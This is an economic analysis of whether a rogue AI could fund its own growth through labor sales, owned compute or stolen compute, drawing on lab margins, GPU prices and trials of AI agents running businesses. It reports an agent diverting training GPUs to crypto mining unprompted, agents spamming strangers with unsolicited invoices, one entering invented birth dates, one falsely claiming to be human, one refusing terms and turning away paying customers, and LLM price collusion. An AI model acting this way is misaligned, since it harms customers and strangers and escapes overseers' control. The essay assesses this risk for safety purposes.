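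For a rogue AI, though, it hardly matters who is right about human wages. If wages are low, its work sells for little, but another hour of compute also produces little of value and so rents for little. Decreasing returns matter more in individual trades. Trammell points out that if one industry doubles while the others stay the same, its output usually gets cheaper and its inputs get more expensive. That can happen even when the economy as a whole has constant returns, and the income of an AI that sells translations depends on the price of translations.

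### Where the surplus goes

As the margin disappears in the worked example, buyers gain the difference between what the work is worth to them and what they pay. Operators of AI workers keep whatever is left after they pay for compute, and GPU owners receive the rent.

| Monthly totals | 20 million units | 75 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain | $200 million | $2,813 million |
| Operators' profit | $1,320 million | $0 |
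| GPU owners' income | $280 million | $1,875 million |

Operators, whether lawful or rogue, receive most of the benefit at first but eventually receive none. Most of it then goes to their customers. GPU owners also receive far more than before, but must pay for chips and electricity out of it.

If chips are scarce, the owners do even better. In the version of the example where entry stopped at 30 million units and a price of $70, they receive $2,100 million a month and buyers gain only $450 million. Trammell makes the same point about the worry that a robot could do someone's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do that much valuable work, power plant owners will charge a lot for it.

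Korinek and Suh expect such high returns to be temporary. When machines suddenly become able to do many new tasks, compute is scarce and earns as much as the human labor it replaces. Investors then build more compute until it earns no more than other capital, though Korinek and Suh note that this may take a long time.

### Rented, owned and stolen compute

A rogue AI could therefore earn money by owning compute even after it could no longer earn any by working. How much it would keep depends on how it got the hardware.

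If it rents, it receives $25 per unit, pays $25 and keeps nothing.

If it buys its own GPUs, it keeps the $25, but it had to pay for the GPUs. Hanson's growth model includes a rule for what a computer has to earn:

yearly rent = (interest rate + rate at which computers get cheaper) × price of the computer

Suppose investors want 10% a year and computer prices halve every two years. A $10,000 machine then has to bring in about $3,800 in its first year. Of that, $2,900 covers its loss in value, and the remaining $900 or so is an ordinary return on the investment. An AI that bought such machines would grow its money by about 10% a year, like any other investor, and would need somewhere to house them. It could earn much more by buying them shortly before a shortage, but so could a human speculator.

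A rogue AI that runs on hardware somebody else pays for keeps the whole $25 from an hour of work, apart from minor expenses. Competition does reduce this income, since the same hour sold for $80 when suppliers were selling only 20 million units. But competition can't push the income below the price of compute. When scarce chips raise that price to $70, an AI on stolen compute keeps $70, while an AI on rented compute still keeps nothing.

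The argument that competition erodes a rogue AI's margin applies to income from labor, but not to income from compute the AI owns or has stolen. Stolen compute is the larger exception, because hardware the AI buys earns only an ordinary return.

Stolen compute on its own still doesn't produce exponential growth. Suppose a rogue AI controls 100 hijacked GPUs and spends its earnings on rented ones, with monthly payments and *p*/*c* equal to 1. Income from the hijacked GPUs covers the rent on another 100 GPUs each month, while income from the GPUs it already rents covers only their own rent. After a year it has 1,300 GPUs, compared with 409,600 for an AI that doubles every month. If its rented GPUs earn 5% less than their rent, it never gets past 2,000.

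To grow exponentially, a rogue AI that relies on stolen compute would have to keep stealing more in proportion to what it already had. Whether it could do this depends on how well it can break into computers and how quickly their owners notice, which have little to do with the price of AI work.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

An AI agent reportedly used compute it wasn't paying for to do something that could earn money. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks repeatedly and gets rewards for success. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

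The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. It then compared the times of the alerts with the agent's logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team concluded that the agent had diverted some of the GPUs meant for its training to mining, which raised operating costs. Nobody had asked the agent to mine, and its tasks didn't require it.

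The story became widely known in March 2026, with headlines such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, which makes the mining sound more deliberate than the evidence supports. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains that the mining was a side effect of training, not a conscious decision to go rogue. The agent was still running on its developers' servers, and according to Axios, the developers responded by tightening its restrictions and changing its training.

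An AI that mines cryptocurrency can turn computation into money without finding a customer, proving who it is or doing better work than a company's AI. Many more legitimate AI workers therefore wouldn't directly lower its earnings. A miner that rents its machines can't count on a profit because it competes with other miners, but someone else was paying for ROME's GPUs.

The case is good evidence that an agent can redirect compute to mining without being told to. To grow, a rogue AI would need to collect the proceeds, keep them and spend them on more compute, and the case provides no evidence that an agent can do this.

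### How long the margin lasts

The models mostly describe where prices end up, with much less detail on how quickly they get there. Restrepo does consider two kinds of transition. If compute limits automation, companies automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If algorithms are the limit, companies automate a task as soon as it becomes possible, and wages can drop suddenly.

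In both cases, companies start using AI for a task as soon as it becomes profitable, which leaves no period when an AI could do the work at a profit but nobody has noticed. A rogue AI would make its money in such a period, so we can't use Restrepo's model to estimate how much it would make.

Thompson and colleagues expect the transition to be slow. They cite an analysis which found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that yearly gains in performance per dollar for ordinary processors fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have done much better recently, gaining 49% a year since 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate.

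A delay of that kind wouldn't help a rogue AI, because an AI loses money on a job that a person can do more cheaply. A rogue AI would benefit if competitors were slow to enter after the work became profitable. Hanson's 1994 essay gives one reason for slow entry, which is that jobs differ and newcomers learn most of what they need by working alongside others. But a rogue AI would also have to learn the job, probably without colleagues to teach it.

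Suppose a rogue AI reinvests every month and its margin shrinks by half at regular intervals. Its total growth is then limited, even if it survives forever:

| Time for the margin to halve | Total growth from a 100% starting margin | Total growth from a 5% starting margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.8-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 50-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months | 2.2 million-fold | 2.4-fold |

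An AI that starts with a 5% margin less than triples its capacity if the margin takes a year to halve. One that starts at 100% would be only a nuisance if its margin halved in three months. If halving took twelve months, it could grow two million-fold and become one of the largest users of compute in the world, but its own copies would be driving down the price of its work long before it grew that much.

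## What AI work sells for and what it costs to supply

OpenAI and Anthropic still take in a good deal more than they pay for compute, so competition has not yet removed the margin on AI work.

### What the labs charge over compute

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For an AI lab, most of those costs are for the compute that runs its models. A lab with a gross margin of *g* takes in 1/(1 − *g*) dollars for each dollar of direct cost, so a lab with a 39% margin takes in about $1.64.

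OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $5.7 billion and direct costs of $3.5 billion (龙, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). It was 33% a year earlier. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) puts the margin at 42% for all of 2025, so it rose during that year and has fallen slightly since.

Anthropic published its accounts before listing on the stock market. The investor research firm Sacra uses them in *Anthropic* to calculate that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. Sacra warns that this isn't a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. If some of that spending pays for training new models, the markup on running existing ones is higher than 72%.

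The margin may be much higher. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts Anthropic's margin at 85%. That may be what remains after the cost of serving customers, in which case Anthropic takes in nearly $7 for each dollar it spends on serving them. It can't be the margin after all compute, because compute and infrastructure took at least 48% of revenue in every quarter of 2026 so far.

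| | Share of revenue left | Revenue per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first quarter, after direct costs | 39% | $1.64 |
| Anthropic, second quarter, after compute and infrastructure | 52% | $2.08 |
| Anthropic, third quarter, after compute and infrastructure | 42% | $1.72 |
| Anthropic, third quarter, after all operating expenses | −3% | $0.97 |

An AI that took in $1.64 per dollar of cost would double its capacity in about 1.4 payment cycles under the growth rule. The premise that AI work sells for close to the cost of compute is therefore false for the leading labs' models, at least for now.

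The last row helps explain how such a gap can persist. Anthropic charged far more than its compute cost and still made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute, along with $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, the company had an operating margin of 15%. Anyone who wants to compete with a leading lab must first develop a model, which costs billions, so the price can stay well above the cost of compute without offering newcomers an easy profit.

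### Cheaper tokens and more expensive chips

Labs mostly charge developers by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell sharply during 2026 while GPU rents rose. In the worked example with 75 million units, competition reduced the margin in the same two ways, by lowering prices and raising costs.

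Phillips blames cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic for the fall in token prices. According to 张, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Terra model by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in the summer. If Luna had earned OpenAI's average gross margin before the cut, the new price would cover only a third of its direct costs. Either Luna had been far more profitable than average, it had become much cheaper to run, or OpenAI was prepared to lose money on it. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have taken in.

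Competition has not yet evened out prices for similar AI work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google's new model scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, while customers paid about half as much per task. If Google at least covers its compute at that price, a supplier with Google's costs could charge as much as the Claude models do and take in at least about $2 per dollar of compute. Google's costs may be unusually low, though, because it runs models on chips it designs itself.

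Phillips concludes that AI costs more to create than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing. This is true of OpenAI's total costs, which exceeded its revenue by $9.3 billion in the first quarter. But most of that money went into research. A rogue AI that already had a model would care about the cost of running it, and OpenAI's customers paid more than it cost to run OpenAI's models.

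GPU rents depend heavily on the chip and on who is renting. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100, an older but still widely used GPU, based on an index of actual transactions. The median advertised price from 34 providers was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates that newer chips cost about three times as much in late November, at $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300.

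The rise in rents may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Even in the last week of November, the B200 rose 4.7% in price while the B300 fell 5.7%.

Swings of that size matter to a business near break-even. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, told investors of a price increase of about 25% in July. If an AI spent nearly all its money on GPU rent and had been taking in $1.05 per dollar of cost, it would then have taken in only about 84 cents, unless it could raise its own prices. If it had started with OpenAI's ratio of $1.64 per dollar, it would still have taken in $1.31.

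### Who can collect a lab's markup

A rogue AI sells finished work, such as a repaired program or a translated contract. Lawful firms selling the same work often buy tokens from a lab, at a price that includes the lab's markup. Competition between these firms can't push the price of the work below what they spend on tokens for long.

Suppose a job takes $1.00 of compute and the lab charges $1.64 for it, OpenAI's average markup. If tokens are the only cost for lawful firms, competition brings the price of the job down to $1.64. Suppose also that a rogue AI running its own model pays 20% more for compute than the lab does. Its prospects then depend on which model it uses:

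| Model behind the rogue AI's work | Price of the job | Its cost | *p*/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's model, bought as a customer | $1.64 | $1.64 | 1.00 |
| Its own copy of the lab's model | $1.64 | $1.20 | 1.37 |
| An open-weight model that needs twice the compute | $1.64 | $2.40 | 0.68 |
| An equally good open-weight model, which hosts sell for $1.10 | $1.10 | $1.20 | 0.92 |

Only the AI with its own copy of the lab's weights can collect the markup. The customer pays it to the lab, and the AI with the less efficient model spends more than the markup on extra compute.

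In the last row, no one earns a markup. Once an open-weight model can do the job as well as the lab's model, lawful firms can pay a host (a company that runs published models for customers) to run it. The price of the job then falls to what hosts charge, and even a stolen copy of the lab's model is no longer worth running for it. A rogue AI with leading weights would therefore have to keep moving to work that open-weight models can't do yet, and those models are only a few months behind.

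This kind of competition is already happening. According to Sacra, Fireworks is one of several American hosts that offer Kimi K3, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model instead of relying entirely on a lab's models. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most are slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model can do a lot of the work.

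### What a host has to charge

A host doesn't have to recover the cost of developing the model, so its lowest sustainable price depends mostly on GPU rent and on how many tokens it gets from each GPU:

GPU cost per million tokens = rent per hour / millions of tokens per hour

The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in early 2025, in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, that its servers, each with eight H800s (a version of the H100 made for China), averaged about 14,800 tokens a second when generating answers, or 53 million an hour. Eight H100s rent for $21.92 an hour at $2.74 each, so a host that matched DeepSeek's speed would pay about 41 cents in rent per million tokens generated. A host that ran at a tenth of that speed would pay $4.11. Processing the customer's prompt costs extra.

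DeepSeek calculated that charging its full list price for every token would have brought in 6.45 times the rental value of its GPUs. Its actual income was much lower because it gave many tokens away and offered discounts. The calculation still shows how far a very efficient host's list price can exceed its costs, and therefore how far prices could fall if several hosts became equally efficient. As prices fell, a less efficient seller would start losing money long before those hosts did.

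Hosts increase their total output by serving many customers at once. To generate one token, a GPU has to read a large part of the model's weights from memory, which takes about the same time for one customer as for fifty. If each read takes a fiftieth of a second, the GPU generates 50 tokens a second for one customer, but a total of 2,500 for fifty. Adding customers keeps raising total output in this way until the limit is how fast the GPU can do arithmetic rather than how fast it can read memory.

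DeepSeek spread each copy of its model over 32 GPUs for reading prompts and 144 for writing answers. Renting those GPUs at the H100 price would cost about $480 an hour, and the operator would need enough customers to keep them busy.

### Could pricing software keep prices up?

Economists have found that pricing software can learn not to undercut competitors, but the argument so far has assumed that sellers undercut each other whenever it is profitable.

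*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar but not identical products. A program set each seller's price, choosing from 15 options based on what both sellers had charged last time and learning by trial and error which choices led to more profit. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Each unit cost $1.00 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about $1.92.

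After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs had typically captured 70–90% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn over ordinary competitors. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds. The second program's response made undercutting unprofitable, so the high prices were stable.

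Large language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market and told them to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting that they collude. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than competitors normally would. When also reminded that a lower price usually sells more units, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price.

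If the labs' pricing software behaved like this, a rogue AI could benefit more than the labs. It could charge slightly less than they did and sell everything it could produce. The labs might not respond, because a price war would cost them far more than losing a few customers.

But the effect weakens as more sellers join. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs captured 85% of the extra profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Their main experiment also kept the number of sellers fixed, whereas a company that sees hosts earning high margins on an open-weight model can download the model and start hosting it too. OpenAI and Anthropic were also in a price war in 2026, which is evidence against tacit coordination between them. Coordination by software seems most plausible for the best models, which only a few labs can offer, and a rogue AI would need weights of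 similar quality to benefit from the higher prices.

Even under normal competition, the price in the simulation was 47% above cost because some buyers preferred one product to the other. AI models differ too, and their makers can charge extra for what people like about them. An anonymous seller with no reputation would have trouble doing the same.

### What a rogue AI would save

A rogue AI's largest saving is on development. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter, about two and a half times its direct costs. To cover both from sales, it would have needed about $3.46 in revenue per dollar of direct cost, but it took in $1.64. Hosts of open-weight models also avoid this expense, so a rogue AI gains no advantage over them.

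Avoiding tax would probably save a rogue AI little. Companies pay corporation tax on profits, and competition leaves little profit to tax. Sales taxes can be a bigger share of the price, but in countries with a value-added tax, business customers can usually claim it back, so a seller that doesn't charge it saves them little.

Supervision and following the rules also add to the cost of supplying legitimate AI work. A responsible company pays people to check its AI's work, runs software that monitors the AI, and turns down some profitable jobs. Its AI may also work more slowly because it has to stop and ask permission. Together, these expenses and losses make up the safety cost, often called the alignment tax. A rogue AI has no reason to pay for human oversight, but it would still have to catch mistakes that would make its customers refuse to pay.

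If every lawful supplier has to bear the safety cost, competition can't push the price below compute plus that cost, because lawful suppliers would leave the market first. A rogue AI that avoids the safety cost can keep what it saves, minus any extra costs of being rogue.

The price floor holds only if lawful suppliers can't avoid the cost of supervision. If some countries don't require supervision and buyers can order from them, firms there will sell for less and the floor will disappear. It will also disappear if people can legally run open-weight models without supervision and the work is good enough.

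### What a rogue AI would pay extra

Lack of scale is probably a rogue AI's hardest problem. The forum commenter who predicted that lone agents would die out argued in July 2026 that self-hosting Kimi K3 is expensive without economies of scale, and difficult enough that doing it would earn you brief attention online. A hobbyist can settle for a smaller model, but a rogue AI has to compete for hardware and customers with organizations that use the best models.

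Current rental prices support the commenter's claim. Kimi K3 needs about eight GPUs. If they were B300s, renting them would cost about $87 an hour, or $63,000 a month, which is more than Runpod's default limit for a new account. Serving the model efficiently may take 64 GPUs, which would cost more than $500,000 a month at the same rate.

A rogue AI could avoid these bills by buying tokens from a host. The host's scale would keep the price low, and the AI would pay only for what it used. But lawful competitors can do the same, and the host can close the account. This works only if the rogue AI runs on a published model, because a host doesn't offer a leaked model or one that has changed its own weights.

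Long contracts are a less serious problem than they first appear. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what customers pay for a year's use of enough chips to draw one megawatt of power:

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt for a year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
| Three years | more than $20 million |
| Five years or more | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

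Short commitments cost two to four times as much as five-year ones, though part of the gap reflects differences in chips, signing dates and customers' credit. A rogue AI would struggle to sign a five-year contract, so it would seem to face a large cost disadvantage.

But lawful companies rent short-term compute as well. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on it in the third quarter, half of its compute and infrastructure bill. A company expands only if the extra work covers the cost of the extra compute, and while chips are scarce, it pays the short-term price for that compute. Companies with cheap old contracts have little reason to undercut everyone, because they can sell the work at the going price and keep the difference, which economists call an economic rent. The rogue AI doesn't earn this rent, but its costs may be no higher than those of the lawful supplier that sets the price.

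A rogue AI is at a disadvantage if it pays more than its rivals for the same short-term compute. The median advertised H100 price is 29% above the index of transaction prices. The two come from different samples, but companies that negotiate probably pay less. If the price of AI work had fallen to its rivals' compute cost, a rogue AI paying 29% more for compute would lose about 22% of its capacity in every cycle of selling work and buying compute with the proceeds.

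Without access to banks, the AI also has fewer hosts to choose from and can't borrow to get through a bad month. Without a reputation, it may have to do unpaid trial work.

Finally, a shutdown in the middle of a job wastes the compute already spent on it and may lose the customer too.

### Thirty cents of supervision

An example with invented numbers puts the savings and the extra costs together. Suppose lawful suppliers spend $1.00 on compute for each unit of work and $0.30 on supervision. Competition brings the price down to $1.30, where they break even. A rogue AI skips the supervision but pays 20% more for compute, so each unit costs it $1.20:

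*p*/*c* = 1.30 / 1.20 ≈ 1.083

doubling time = ln 2 / ln 1.083 ≈ 8.7 cycles

With monthly cycles, the AI doubles in about nine months and grows 2.6-fold in a year. The world's compute capacity happens to have been growing at the same rate, so the AI would roughly hold its share if rents stayed constant.

The rogue AI grows only because lawful suppliers pay for supervision. Without that cost, they would charge $1.00, and the rogue AI would get back only 83 cents for each dollar it spent, losing half its capacity in less than four cycles.

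More generally, the AI grows if the safety cost, as a share of compute, is larger than its own overhead. The table gives *p*/*c* for other combinations:

| Rivals' supervision cost per $1.00 of compute | Overhead of 10% | Overhead of 20% | Overhead of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| $0.10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| $0.30 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| $0.50 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.07 |

Nobody has measured a rogue AI's overhead, and 20% may be too low. The overhead could be several hundred percent for a rogue AI running Kimi K3 on eight GPUs with few customers. It could be close to zero for a small model that runs well on one chip, but many lawful firms could run that model too, perhaps with hardly any supervision.

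The 8% margin is fragile even if both invented numbers are right. If the AI loses 5% of its compute before finishing the work, *p*/*c* falls to 1.03 and doubling takes 24 cycles. If buyers will pay only $1.20 for work that no responsible company has supervised, the AI just breaks even. Some buyers would probably insist on a discount, since supervision catches mistakes that would cost them money.

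Rules that make supervision more expensive could help the rogue AI if only its competitors obey them. If new regulations doubled the supervision cost to $0.60 and unsupervised work remained just as easy to sell, the price would rise to $1.60 and the rogue AI would double in about two and a half cycles instead of nine. If better monitoring software instead reduced the supervision cost to $0.20, the rogue AI would stop growing.

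## Trials in which AI agents had to earn money

Customers pay OpenAI more than it costs to run its models, but an AI that has to find its own customers may do much worse. Several organizations have given AI agents money and told them to make more. In open markets, most of the agents lost money.

An agent may fail to earn because the work is too hard for it, because nobody hears about the good work it does, because buyers distrust it or have no way to pay it, or because they buy the same work for less from an AI that is just as good. Only the last reason supports the argument that sanctioned AI labor erodes a rogue AI's margin. The others would keep an agent poor even if it had no competitors, and some of them may disappear as agents improve.

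If undercutting is to blame, there should be people who saw the agent's offer, wanted the work and got it for less elsewhere.

### Seven agents and eleven visitors

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test of seven leading models. Each had $300 in a bank account, an unrestricted Mac, an email address, a way to take card payments, and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together they earned nothing from anyone else. (One agent paid itself $5.)

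The agents spent about $360 of their cash, and running the models cost roughly another $2,800. To break even, each agent would have had to earn more than $6 an hour, 24 hours a day, even though almost all of them chose to stay idle most of the time.

The agents had little trouble making something to sell. One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, set up a service that checks public code for problems. A programmer who got a free audit in exchange for a post wrote that it was useful. But the agent soon reached its email limits. It then sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had ordered nothing, because the payment company would email each invoice for it. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and voided the invoices.

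Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, offered to rewrite résumés. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and emailed them so often that one complained of about three messages a day. It also sent $81 in unsolicited invoices.

The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and bought advertisements that appeared 76 times, which together brought 11 real visitors to their websites. This is good evidence that the agents couldn't find buyers, and their spam can't have helped anyone trust them. The low traffic is not evidence of undercutting, because almost nobody saw the agents' prices.

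Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier run in which the agent took over an existing product, a simple iPhone app called GutCheck with 61 users. The agent had $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. It made no new revenue, and the run lost $447.

Many of its problems came from systems designed for human users. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. The founder of a patients' group gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum, but a bot check blocked it. The founder eventually posted the message for it.

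The agent also had trouble spending money. A fault in the bank's software hid the security code of the agent's payment card. When its session with a second card provider expired, the agent logged back in with the wrong email address, which belonged to an empty account. A person could probably have fixed either problem with a phone call.

In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. By then the app had 66 users, and the agent had paid a testing service $99.50 to recruit people to try it. Access to customers looks like a bigger problem than cheaper competitors. If price had been the obstacle, making the app free should have attracted more users, although it was free only shortly before the deadline.

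### Agents that have to pay for themselves

Futurism, a technology news site, received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on iLands, a network of user-created AI agents. Many offered to write articles for money. An agent called Yun wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). Its service listing had received no orders in 26 days, and every action used up some of its limited token budget.

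Tangermann pointed out that Futurism could generate such articles for free with ChatGPT. This is the clearest hint of undercutting in any of these trials, because the buyer compared the agent with a sanctioned AI and found the sanctioned AI cheaper. OpenAI pays for its free users' compute, so the competing price was below the cost of compute, which is where prices should settle according to the erosion argument.

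But Tangermann also wrote that Futurism doesn't want AI-written articles. Another publication that Yun considered has a policy against them. Both would probably have turned Yun down even if ChatGPT didn't exist, so buyers' distrust of AI writing explains the lack of orders at least as well as competition does.

Automaton, an open-source project from early 2026, was a more ambitious attempt at a self-funding agent. Its creator, Sigil Wen, says the agent needs no human operator, can copy itself, and is subject to the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An accompanying service, Conway Cloud, rents servers and models to agents that have no human account. They pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant value against an ordinary currency. Automaton therefore removes one of the barriers that Qu and colleagues described, at least for spending money.

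BestHub's *Automaton* reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within a few days of the launch. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands were running by February. They sought income from online software and from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and were using up $1,000 server credits within minutes. An agent that spends $1,000 every ten minutes has to earn $6,000 an hour to keep running.

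These figures cover registrations and spending, not earnings. Wen later bought more servers for Conway Cloud because the service was expanding. The project is good evidence that agents can buy compute without a bank, and that someone can build a business renting it to them. It is unclear whether any of the agents earned enough to cover its own costs.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI that has $100 and 60 days to make $10,000 in revenue. A human had to open its accounts because an AI can't legally open them. The AI sells a $39 guide to running a similar agent, and by the end of its second day it had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also found another AI selling similar kits, whose website still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

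Few people probably want to buy such kits from an AI that has made no money with them. That is a more likely explanation than competition between two equal AIs, because a rival with no sales hasn't taken any customers.

### Fifteen businesses with advertising

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, launched a larger trial on November 30, 2026. Three current models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each, according to the results page of the company's *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

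Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the revenue for each model. Adding the losses back shows how much the businesses took in for each dollar they spent:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Revenue per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $0.09 |

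These costs exclude the compute that ran the models. Compute can be a large expense for an agent competing for money. Hugging Face's *Beyond Static Benchmarks* found that some agents in a live contest seemed to use compute worth more at retail prices than the rewards they could win, although discounts may have lowered their real costs.

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too strictly. A rogue AI might be less cautious, but it wouldn't necessarily make more money. Gemini 4 Neon, which was the most independent of the three and twice entered invented birth dates on forms, lost the most.

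Claude Fable 5.2's sales show that strangers will pay an AI for some kinds of work. It earned the most revenue from same-day printed funeral programs ($338), followed by energy reports for building permits ($316). The permit business took in about 70 cents for each dollar it spent.

Finding buyers was expensive. All 12 sales came through Google's advertisements, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, and with the same average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640. It would still have made a small loss on spending of about $1,710, before paying for compute. (At either rate, Bottleneck Labs' 11 visitors would have produced less than half a sale.)

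Competition might erode an agent's margin through advertising as well as prices. Google sells most search advertisements by auction, so if many AI businesses want the same customers, they will bid up the cost of a click. The money would then go to Google, much as it goes to GPU owners when compute is scarce. The trial didn't test this, and it lasted only three days, which is too short to show whether a business was bad or just new.

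Andon Labs also required the product to be something customers couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot. This rule excludes the work where sanctioned AI competes most directly. The losses therefore can't be evidence that chatbots undercut the agents, and agents selling ordinary writing or translation might have done even worse.

### Shops with customers already in the building

Project Vend began in 2025 as a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, a modified version of Anthropic's Claude model, ran the shop. Anthropic conducted the experiment with Andon Labs and regarded it as a preliminary test of whether an AI could manage and acquire economic resources.

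Claudius lost money. Anthropic recounts that employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It had customers who could pay, so it failed because it was bad at the job. Another of Andon Labs' machines went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked its agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

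The partners changed the setup for a second phase, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much happier with it. A year after the first experiment, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office machine had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson runs the company behind the experiment and gave no profit figures, but the claim is plausible because agents have improved quickly in the company's simulations.

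The vending machines also had a lot of help that a rogue AI would have to arrange itself. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales before costs. Staff who were curious about AI walked past every day, and Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee.

Andon Labs' agents have had mixed results outside offices. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a successful café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs signed the lease before an agent called Mona took over. In September, Slashdot reported that an AI-run store in San Francisco had no customers and fast-growing losses. Both businesses had a lawful company to sign contracts and pay bills, so access to banking can't explain why the café did so much better.

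### When the vending machines compete

The simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the same models have run a business both alone and against rivals. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulated vending machine that an agent has to stock and price over a long period, partly to test whether AI could acquire capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model failed badly in some runs, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and it rarely recovered.

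Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives a model $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers by email, negotiates prices, restocks the machine and deals with customers who want refunds. It pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some go out of business.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428 after $104 of model use. That is a profit of about $134 per dollar of model use, which looks very profitable for a rogue AI.

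Most of that profit probably comes from the site, though. If anyone could put a machine on a good corner for $2 a day and have GPT-6 Sol run it for $104 a year, many people would. Other machines would appear nearby, or the owner of the corner would raise the rent, but neither can happen in the simulation.

Vending-Bench Arena adds some competition by putting several agents' machines at the same location. The three new models each ran six times alone and then played four Arena games against each other. After subtracting the $500 they started with, their average gains were:

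| Model | Alone | Against two rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $13,928 | $10,030 | −28% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,037 | $7,430 | −26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,735 | $7,594 | −13% |

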